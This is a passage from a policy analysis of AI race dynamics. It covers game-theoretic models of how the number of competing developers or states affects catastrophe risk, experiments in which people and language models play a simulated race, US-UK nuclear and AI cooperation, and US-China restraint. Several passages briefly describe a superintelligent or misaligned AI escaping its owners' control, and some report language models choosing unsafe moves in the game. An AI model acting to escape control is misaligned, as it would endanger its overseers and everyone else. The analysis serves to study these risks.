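In this model, each additional team makes all the teams more careless, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose from its own shortcuts.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Capable teams can be careful while weak ones take more risks, and the equilibrium safety level is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster for two and three teams at an enmity of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

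| What each team knows | Teams | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Only its own | 2 | 67% | 33% | 3.7% |
| | 3 | 75% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 67% | 42% | 16% |
| | 3 | 75% | 53% | 22% |

A third team adds no risk in two situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ is at least three times e. Neither two teams nor three would then cut any corners, so the risk is zero either way. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger when capabilities are unknown, but their own formula doesn't support this when capability matters this much.

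If each team knows only its own capability, a third team can make the race safer, but only when the race is already fairly safe. Only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which happens less often with three teams than with two. At an enmity of 1, three teams become safer than two when μ passes about 5.1, where the risk with either number is about 5%. At an enmity of 0.5, the switch comes at a μ of about 2.7 and a risk of about 11%.

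In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information generally makes the race more dangerous, which surprised them. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to the case where nobody knows any team's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmark scores have since made it much easier to see who is ahead, although laboratories still keep some AI systems private. The race in 2026 is probably closer to the case where capabilities are public, and in that case the model finds that a third team always adds risk.

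### A model in which two is the worst number

The economist Mattias Polborn reaches the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a new technology. A higher x means looser restrictions, which make the technology stronger and more dangerous. If any player's x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the highest x.

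If the players survive, player i wins a prize with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive a technological edge is. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π for winning, and 0 for surviving without winning. A player with π = 0.1 would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe only for at least a 10% chance of winning.

Any player below the highest x can catch up without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium they all choose the same level. They can stop at a given level only if nobody would gain by going slightly further, which requires

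(N − 1)/N² · π/(1 + π/N) · α ≤ ε(x).

The left side measures a player's incentive to go further. If one player loosens its restrictions by 1%, its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The π in the numerator is the value of winning. The denominator, 1 + π/N, is what a player loses in a catastrophe, with 1 for its survival and π/N for its 1/N chance of the prize. On the right, ε(x) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. In Polborn's example, the chance of survival falls from 60% to 58.8% as x goes from 100 to 101, which is a 2% fall, so the elasticity is 2. The larger the left side, the more dangerous the technology has to become before the players stop.

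With α = 1 and π = 0.1, the left side is 0.0238 for two players and 0.0215 for three, so three players stop slightly sooner. Among three evenly matched players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The main downside of going further doesn't shrink in the same way, because a player who dies loses just as much no matter how many others die.

The difference is small, though. Polborn gives an example where danger rises in proportion to x. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% for two players and 6.1% for three. With α = 30, it is about 42% for two, and a third player lowers it by less than three percentage points. In this model, the decisiveness of an advantage affects the risk far more than whether there are two players or three.

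The result also holds only if the newcomer is no more reckless than the others. Polborn shows that the player who most wants to win sets the level for everybody. If the third player has π = 0.2 while the other two have 0.1, the left side rises to 0.0417, nearly double its value with two players. Even a third player with π = 0.111 would cancel the benefit of adding one. If each player's π is drawn at random between zero and some small maximum, the highest of three will on average be an eighth larger than the highest of two, which makes three players almost exactly as dangerous as two.

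Polborn's ranking reverses if players want to win badly enough. The left side is απ/(4 + 2π) for two players and 2απ/(9 + 3π) for three. These are equal at π = 1, and three players are worse when π is higher. For instance, at π = 2 and α = 1, the left side is 0.25 for two players and 0.267 for three.

Polborn considers π = 1 extreme, since it describes someone who is indifferent between surviving without the prize and an even chance of victory or catastrophe. It looks less extreme when expressed as enmity (e). Armstrong and colleagues set the payoffs at 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing and 0 for disaster, so π equals e/(1 − e), and a π of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. A government is past the point where Polborn's result reverses if it thinks a rival's victory would be more than half as bad as a catastrophe, and some officials in Washington and Beijing may well think so.

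Polborn's ranking also compares the best equilibrium for each number of players. As in the trust dilemma, everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one, but players need trust to reach it, and trust is harder to secure among three players than between two.

### Why the two models disagree

Different levels of enmity explain only part of the disagreement. A π of 0.1 in Polborn's model corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09 in *Racing to the Precipice*. At that enmity, with μ = 1 and public capabilities, adding a third team still raises the risk from about 9% to about 13%.

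The rest of the difference comes from whose safety choice can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause one. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team's own shortcuts can hurt it only if it wins, and a third team lowers the chance of that from a half to a third. The temptation to cut corners stays the same, but the risk to the team that cuts them falls. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins. Adding a third player reduces the temptation to be reckless but leaves most of that risk in place.

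The model by Armstrong and colleagues fits AGI better if the first system determines the outcome, for example by giving its owner the power to stop all the others. Polborn's model fits better if several states end up running AGI at the same time, so that the least careful of them endangers everyone.

However, Polborn also assumes that all players face the same unknown threshold, so three systems at a given level are no more dangerous than one. This assumption fits one of his examples, the Manhattan Project scientists' worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because the physics would be the same for every bomb. It fits misalignment less well, since one developer's training run can go wrong where another's does not. With α = 1 and π = 0.1, the risk in Polborn's example is 2.3% for two players and 2.1% for three. If each system carried that risk separately and the players'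 choices stayed the same, the total risk would be 4.6% with two systems and 6.2% with three.

Competitors can also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's trial. Waiting for somebody else to go first works well with most technologies, but it is of little use if the first failure kills everyone.

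### Dividing the resources

A year after his solo paper, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which presents a model in which more competitors make the race riskier. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, which raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster.

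There is also a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they keep racing even though they expect it to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of disaster on one side of the critical size and increases it on the other. According to the school's account, more resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, since these have room to spend on safety as well as speed.

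The assumption that competitors share a fixed pool of resources fits companies competing for the same chips and researchers better than it fits states. A third state usually brings its own money, electricity and scientists, so it enlarges the pool as well as taking a share of it. Chips may be an exception, because every country depends on the same few manufacturers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a newcomer can make the race safer. A publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed improves the outcome in some conditions, partly because private competitors become more cautious in response. A credible promise by one firm to go slower can have a similar effect. Together with the reckless third player in Polborn's earlier model, these results suggest that a newcomer's effect depends heavily on its priorities.

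### Putting numbers on shared hazard

The economist Li Gan gives the most detailed estimates for different numbers of competitors in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models the period after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also delays the rewards and lets rivals get ahead.

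Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Hazard here is the risk of catastrophe accumulated over the period. The minimum reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)w,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The discount rate appears N times because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard as its own doing. The N − 1 is the number of rivals from which it could take the prize. A newcomer lowers w, but not by enough to offset the rise in N − 1, so the minimum always goes up.

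| Laboratories | Minimum hazard reduction per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability. He then set κ so that the model would produce this behaviour. The rows for two and four are the same model's results for those numbers of laboratories. They are useful for seeing which way the risk moves and roughly how far, but they aren't forecasts.

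Gan also considers the case where each laboratory carries its own fixed hazard, instead of all of them dividing a fixed total. Adding laboratories can then make each one slow down, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with every addition from one laboratory to five, because more systems could go wrong. Polborn's single shared threshold leaves out this possibility.

Other changes can reduce the risk without removing a competitor. If a head start is half as decisive, three laboratories have a 49% risk of catastrophe, slightly less than two laboratories have in the original race. If all three follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. This agreement lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, compared with 22 for going from three racing laboratories to two.

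One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit does. If one of the three slows to the speed of the common limit, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If one of N laboratories in an even race slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps no matter who wins. That threshold is zero for two laboratories, so the rival always slows a little, but with three the prize has to be more than three times what each laboratory keeps, and if it is smaller the others speed up.

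If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the number of laboratories would not affect how fast they chose to go. Gan finds that they would slow to the common limit. He notes that real releases fall well short of this, because developers publish late and keep some research private. What they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Competitors who copy success

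These models all assume that competitors work out their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing well. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers who skip precautions work s times as fast as those who take them, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose all their gains.

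When the race is short and the prize for winning is large, there are three possible outcomes. With s = 1.5 and two competitors, the type of development that spreads is also the one that is better for the group if p is below 0.33, where it is unsafe, or above 0.78, where it is safe. Between those values, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off developing safely, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

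Han and colleagues report that these results hold for larger races too, with the main change at an upper boundary. It is possible to work out how far the top of the middle range moves. If only the final prize matters, a safe developer gets a share of it only when everyone is safe. An unsafe developer shares it with any other unsafe ones. With two competitors, averaging over the possible opponents makes safety the strategy that spreads when

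1/2 > s(1 − p)(1 + 1/2), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With three competitors the same comparison is

1/3 > s(1 − p)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), which means p > 1 − 1/(5.5s).

At s = 1.5, adding a third competitor raises the top of the middle range from 0.78 to 0.88 and leaves the bottom at 0.33, so developers do the wrong thing over a wider range of risks. If the probability of a setback is 0.8, for example, two competitors would learn to be careful but three would not.

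The conclusion that unsafe development is best for everyone when the risk is low doesn't apply to AGI, because in this model a developer that suffers a setback loses only its winnings. A 30% chance of losing the prize may be worth taking to get a product sooner, but a 30% chance of killing everyone would not be.

### People and language models in the race

Two experiments from 2026 tested behaviour in a version of this race. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything.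 The probability of that loss rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race.

The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. In an unplanned analysis of 338 players, the opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this is weaker. Similarly, in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind always races.

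If real competitors copy each other's recklessness like this, a third would give each of them another rival to copy. Everyone in the experiment played in pairs, so it can't show whether that happens.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game, then ran races with three, four and five players. In the two-player races, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The larger races had no human players and used only two models, both from OpenAI.

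| Model | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-5.4-nano's jump from 54% to 84% may not show that a third competitor encourages recklessness, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. With two players, each earned 1 point a round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. With three, these payoffs fell to 0.33 and 1.33, so players who were all unsafe earned four times as much as players who were all safe, up from twice as much. The instructions were also longer, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to group size.

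Language models may also follow the game poorly. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling the models to be risk-seeking instead of cautious also raised their Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

Neither experiment included a disaster that harms everyone. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and a careless loser kept its points. Both therefore tested how people and language models behave when racing puts only their own points at risk. Nobody has yet run an experiment that compares two human players with three, under the same payoffs, when any player could cause a catastrophe for all of them. Such an experiment would help settle the disagreement between Polborn and the other modellers.

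## Would two allies, such as the US and UK, be safer than two rivals?

Two allies would probably be safer than two equally careful rivals, because neither would have much to fear if the other reached AGI first. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, cutting the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.1 can lower the risk of disaster from 67% to about 10%. But friendship between governments doesn't make AGI easier to align, and allies tend to make the same mistakes. Britain can't yet build frontier AI alone, so this section starts with a hypothetical Britain that can.

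### What an alliance changes

In the harsher version of the trust dilemma, a state had to be 87.5% sure of its rival before restraint made sense. Britain might find an American victory only slightly worse than a race between the two countries. Suppose being the only one to hold back is worth 1.8 to Britain, instead of −5, and a race is worth 2. If p is the probability that the US holds back, Britain should do the same when

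4p + 1.8(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one sixth. If Britain would actually prefer an American victory to a race, it should hold back whatever it expects the US to do.

The figure of 1.8 is based on the assumption that the American AGI stays under control. One that escaped would be as dangerous to Britain as a Chinese one, so British officials who thought their own developers were more careful might still want to build AGI first.

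Allies can also inspect each other more easily, since they are less likely to use what they learn to win a race. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky argues that banning AI would require credible threats of military action against former US allies. Carl Shulman, a co-author of Armstrong's race model, suggests in a comment that the US could reduce this conflict by sharing AI with its allies, or at least by letting them place people inside American projects to monitor compliance. The US and UK have also shared intelligence for decades, which would help them spot a secret project in a third country.

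War between the two builders is very unlikely if they are allies, but power may become more concentrated. A rival with its own AGI would resist an American government that tried to use AGI to dominate everyone else, whereas an ally that relied on the US for its defence might go along with it.

### What it leaves alone

An alliance doesn't directly make AGI easier to align. If a training method has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned AGI, that chance is the same in London and San Francisco. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says that his pessimism comes mainly from technical difficulties, and that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. People who think alignment is easier can be more hopeful about what allies would do with the extra time, but it would help only if the allies spent it on safety.

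An alliance between the US and UK wouldn't remove commercial pressure, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other within the US. Allied governments also compete for investment and tax revenue, which has already disrupted US–UK cooperation on AI.

Shared mistakes are a subtler problem, because they come from the same closeness that makes allies safer. Suppose that going ahead with AGI would be a mistake, and that each state again has a 0.9 chance of holding back, but that when the US holds back, Britain follows with probability 0.97. Both then hold back with probability

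0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873.

The chance that at least one goes ahead is now 12.7%, compared with 19% for two independent states and 10% for the US alone. So a second builder that nearly always makes the same choice as the first adds fairly little risk.

But Britain also tends to follow when the US goes ahead by mistake. If Britain still holds back 90% of the time overall, it goes ahead in 73% of the cases where the US does. The chance that both make the mistake rises from 1% to 7.3%. This is a serious drawback if Britain's job is to check American decisions. The table shows how the chance that somebody goes ahead by mistake depends on Britain's role.

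| Britain's role | Britain decides independently | Britain tends to follow the US |
|---|---|---|
| Has no say and builds nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Builds its own AGI | 19% | 12.7% |
| Builds nothing, but the US needs its consent | 1% | 7.3% |

On these numbers, Britain is most useful if the US needs its consent, and much more useful in that role if it makes its judgments independently. But a consent rule also lets either state block a safe system.

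Real allies are likely to fall somewhere between the two columns. One reason they would agree is that they use the same tools. Britain's AISI publishes testing software called Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that other national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including in the US. A Chinese tester with different tools might catch mistakes that British and American ones both miss, though the US would have more reason to doubt its honesty.

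### Sharing the atomic bomb

The US and Britain once had a consent rule for a dangerous new technology, the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement*, which President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, combined the two countries' work on the bomb. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give other countries information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work and allocated scarce materials.

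The US was paying for most of the production, so Churchill let the president decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war. Under the agreement, scientists working on the same problems could exchange information freely, but exchanges about the design and operation of large plants needed separate arrangements, which the committee had to approve.

In July 1945, a month before Hiroshima, Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, so nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped the US.

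The partnership broke down soon after the war, as Arneson describes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum he wrote as the US Secretary of State's adviser on the subject. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides decided to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a statement with Canada's prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help.

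American officials were reluctant to help build such reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack in a future war. Within months of signing the same sentence promising cooperation, the two allies disagreed about what it meant. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to the information because it had given up its own atomic work at home during the war. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build a plutonium plant.

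In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which ended most nuclear sharing with Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. A promise between the two countries' leaders therefore gave Britain little protection once Congress took over the decision.

Britain still had uranium ore that the US needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain's share piled up while the American programme ran short. Arneson lists obtaining this stockpile among the reasons the US reopened talks in November 1947. A new arrangement in January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement, and Britain lost its right to withhold consent. The US then received most of the available ore. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, but Arneson admits that this was more restricted in practice than Britain would have liked.

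Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, hoping to impress the US enough to restore the partnership. A month later the US tested a hydrogen bomb several hundred times as powerful. Churchill's cabinet decided in July 1954 to build one too, and Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957. In the summer of 1958 Congress relaxed the law for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and the Mutual Defence Agreement that July then let the two countries exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

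### What the nuclear history suggests for AGI

Britain built its own nuclear weapons even though its leaders didn't expect an American attack. They wanted influence, and senior ministers concluded in 1954 that Britain had to remain a world power to have it. The US then rewarded Britain for building by resuming nuclear sharing only after Britain had shown it could manage alone. If the US handles access to AGI the same way, it will give its allies a reason to build their own. Offering them access and a real say before they build would weaken that reason, though perhaps not remove it. Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before the McMahon Act passed, so the loss of American help can't fully explain its decision to build.

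The wartime alliance was also an agreement to go faster. The Quebec Agreement begins with the need to finish the project "at the earliest moments", because the allies feared a German bomb. Two allies that don't race each other may still race a third country together, and sharing the work may make them more effective. The low risk for two friendly competitors in race models applies only if nobody else is close behind.

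The comparison between nuclear weapons and AGI fails in some important ways. A bomb mostly does harm when somebody decides to use it, so the US could tolerate a British bomb that it had never inspected. A misaligned AGI could act against its owner's wishes, so the US has a selfish reason to share safety methods with Britain, which it didn't have in 1946. The US and Britain also took twelve years to get from the McMahon Act to the Mutual Defence Agreement. A lead of less than a year could decide who builds AGI first, so a similar quarrel might last until it was too late for cooperation to help.

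Ownership also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. The American and British governments controlled the bombs and most of the uranium supply, so an agreement between them settled who got what. But American companies own the AI models that Britain wants to inspect, and Britain has no obvious equivalent of the uranium stockpile to bargain with. Its closest substitutes are its skilled testers and the Google DeepMind researchers in London.

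### US–UK cooperation on AI

The testing partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, is probably the most useful form of cooperation for safety. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which gave both governments the same evidence about it. Tests of American models can also lead to repairs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the developers' goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt the arrangement.

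Early that month, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested its new model, Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. One official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies". American officials wanted to secure US systems before partners received models that might be able to attack them.

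The administration later reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and news of the reversal on 11 October. The interruption was probably longer, since Kelly had reported the missing Mythos tests on 9 September. Even a month is a long time when developers release new models so often. The request shows that an ally's inspectors may lose access just when a model becomes dangerous enough to be worth inspecting. It had an understandable security motive, though, and doesn't show that the US regards Britain as a rival.

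Military cooperation, by contrast, was growing. In the same week as Politico's report, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership between the two defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. It includes work to protect critical infrastructure and make the two countries' military systems work together. This may strengthen the alliance, but it is not an agreement to slow AI development.

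The broader technology agreement, the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025, was an informal memorandum covering joint AI research, common standards, nuclear energy, quantum technology and exports of AI models and data centres. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the deal fell through almost immediately because of disputes over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the deal was only partly revived, and investors had abandoned some of their pledges.

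None of these disputes was about whether AGI is dangerous. Allies can agree about the technology and still lose a deal on it because they tied the deal to trade. A deal limited to testing might last longer, though Britain would have less to offer in return.

### Is the UK a second decision-maker?

An actor counts as a separate decision-maker only if its decisions can change what happens. Britain would have to be able to go ahead when the US wants to stop, or to stop something the US wants to continue.

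At present Britain could hardly go ahead alone. Its largest AI developer belongs to an American company, and the planned expansion of its computing capacity relies heavily on American investors. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, is also American, and the US already restricts what the company can sell to China. If the US joined a pause and wanted Britain to comply, it could threaten to restrict chips for Britain too. A British project with its own chips and models would reduce this dependence, but it would also move Britain into the riskier middle row of the table.

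Britain has slightly more power to stop AI projects. Parliament could regulate what Google DeepMind does in London, or order a training run there to end. Alphabet could then move the work to another country, so a British ban would probably delay a project rather than prevent it. Britain has even less influence over laboratories in California. By contrast, the US government was already dictating by July 2026 which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

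For now, the US is the only one of the two allies able to build AGI, and it sometimes invites the UK to inspect the work. The UK adds almost nothing to the risk that somebody builds AGI too early, and it reduces that risk only when its testers find a problem and the developer or the US government acts on it.

Britain could try to turn the invitation into a right by passing a law that requires developers to submit models for testing before selling them there. Companies might comply, or they might release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. The government would also have to be willing to upset Washington. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) revealed that days before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, British diplomats were assuring American officials that he wouldn't target US technology firms. Britain's digital services tax takes only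 2% of large technology firms' revenue from British users of services such as search engines and social media, yet Kirkwood notes that the US has threatened countries introducing such taxes with 100% tariffs.

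## Can the US and China restrain themselves by agreement?

The US and China could probably keep an agreement to hold back on AGI if both governments believed that racing endangers the winner as well as the loser, and if each could see enough of the other's work to notice cheating. Most of the two-player models published since 2024 support some version of this claim. So far, though, the two governments have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents.

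### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes the first state with superintelligence will dominate all the others should want to avoid a race to build it. People who want the US to race usually start from the same belief, but conclude that the US must build it first. The paper takes two assumptions from their case and works out what else follows. The first is that superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

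On these assumptions, a race could easily start a war. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the US could avoid this risk while racing. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the US would have no Chinese project to beat. The US might hide its progress, which is hard with a project of that size. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

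The US could also lose control of the AI it built, since an AI that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could defeat those of the US too. The AI would have to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before anyone had developed better ones. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people commanding it would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army.

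Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is 50% in the simplest trust dilemma and 87.5% in the harsher version.

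The threshold is this low because the example treats a race as almost as bad as being left behind. A government that expected to fare reasonably well in a race might put mutual racing at 5 and racing alone at 8, and it would then have to be 71% sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that would rationally race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as one that nobody controls, building is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would make holding back the smaller risk.

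If the first assumption is false and superintelligence brings no decisive advantage, states can tolerate coming second, so they lose their main reason to race and much of their reason to attack a rival. But AI would then be more like electricity, which every country wants and uses everywhere, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could agree to restrict such a technology. If the second assumption is false and governments don't understand the stakes, they have less reason to race but also less reason to negotiate.

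The worst case for an agreement is a government that expects the winner of the race to take everything but doesn't expect the winner to lose control of its AGI. President Trump seems close to this position. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

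### When does caution pay?

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two states are in a prisoner's dilemma and when in a trust dilemma. In their model, two identical countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c.

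When the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating gains a country

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs it c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if G is larger than c and in a trust dilemma if c is larger. For example, let winning be worth 100 and coming second 20, and let a cautious country have a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. G is then 20. If a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000, accelerating has to add only two percentage points of risk before c reaches 20 as well.

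Above that point, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is more than G/c. In the example, it has to be more than 50% sure if c is 40, but only more than 10% sure if c is 200. So the more dangerous a country believes AGI is, the less it needs to trust its rival. But if the rival is certain to accelerate, both countries suffer the loss c whatever the first country does, so in this model its best reply is always to accelerate too.

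Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability h that AGI arrives in each round. Until then they earn money from ordinary AI. Caution can now be stable even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that

h(G − c)/(1 − h)

is less than the extra income a country earns each round by staying cautious instead of accelerating alone. If G exceeds c by 10, caution has to earn about 1.1 more per round when h is 10%, and 10 more when h is 50%. It is hard to see why caution would earn more in the short run, unless accidents drove customers away. As in other repeated games, a threat to race forever after any cheating makes the condition easier to meet, though it helps less as AGI gets closer.

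### How much worse than losing is a catastrophe?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can be ahead of the other. Each chooses to pause, which means taking full precautions, or to race. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the harshest version, where the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0 and a catastrophe −C to both states. A government with C = 2 thinks the gap between losing and catastrophe is twice the gap between winning and losing.

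If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1.

Here r is the 15% risk, W is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1 and two equally capable states, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show how large C must be for each state to pause.

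| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any C | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

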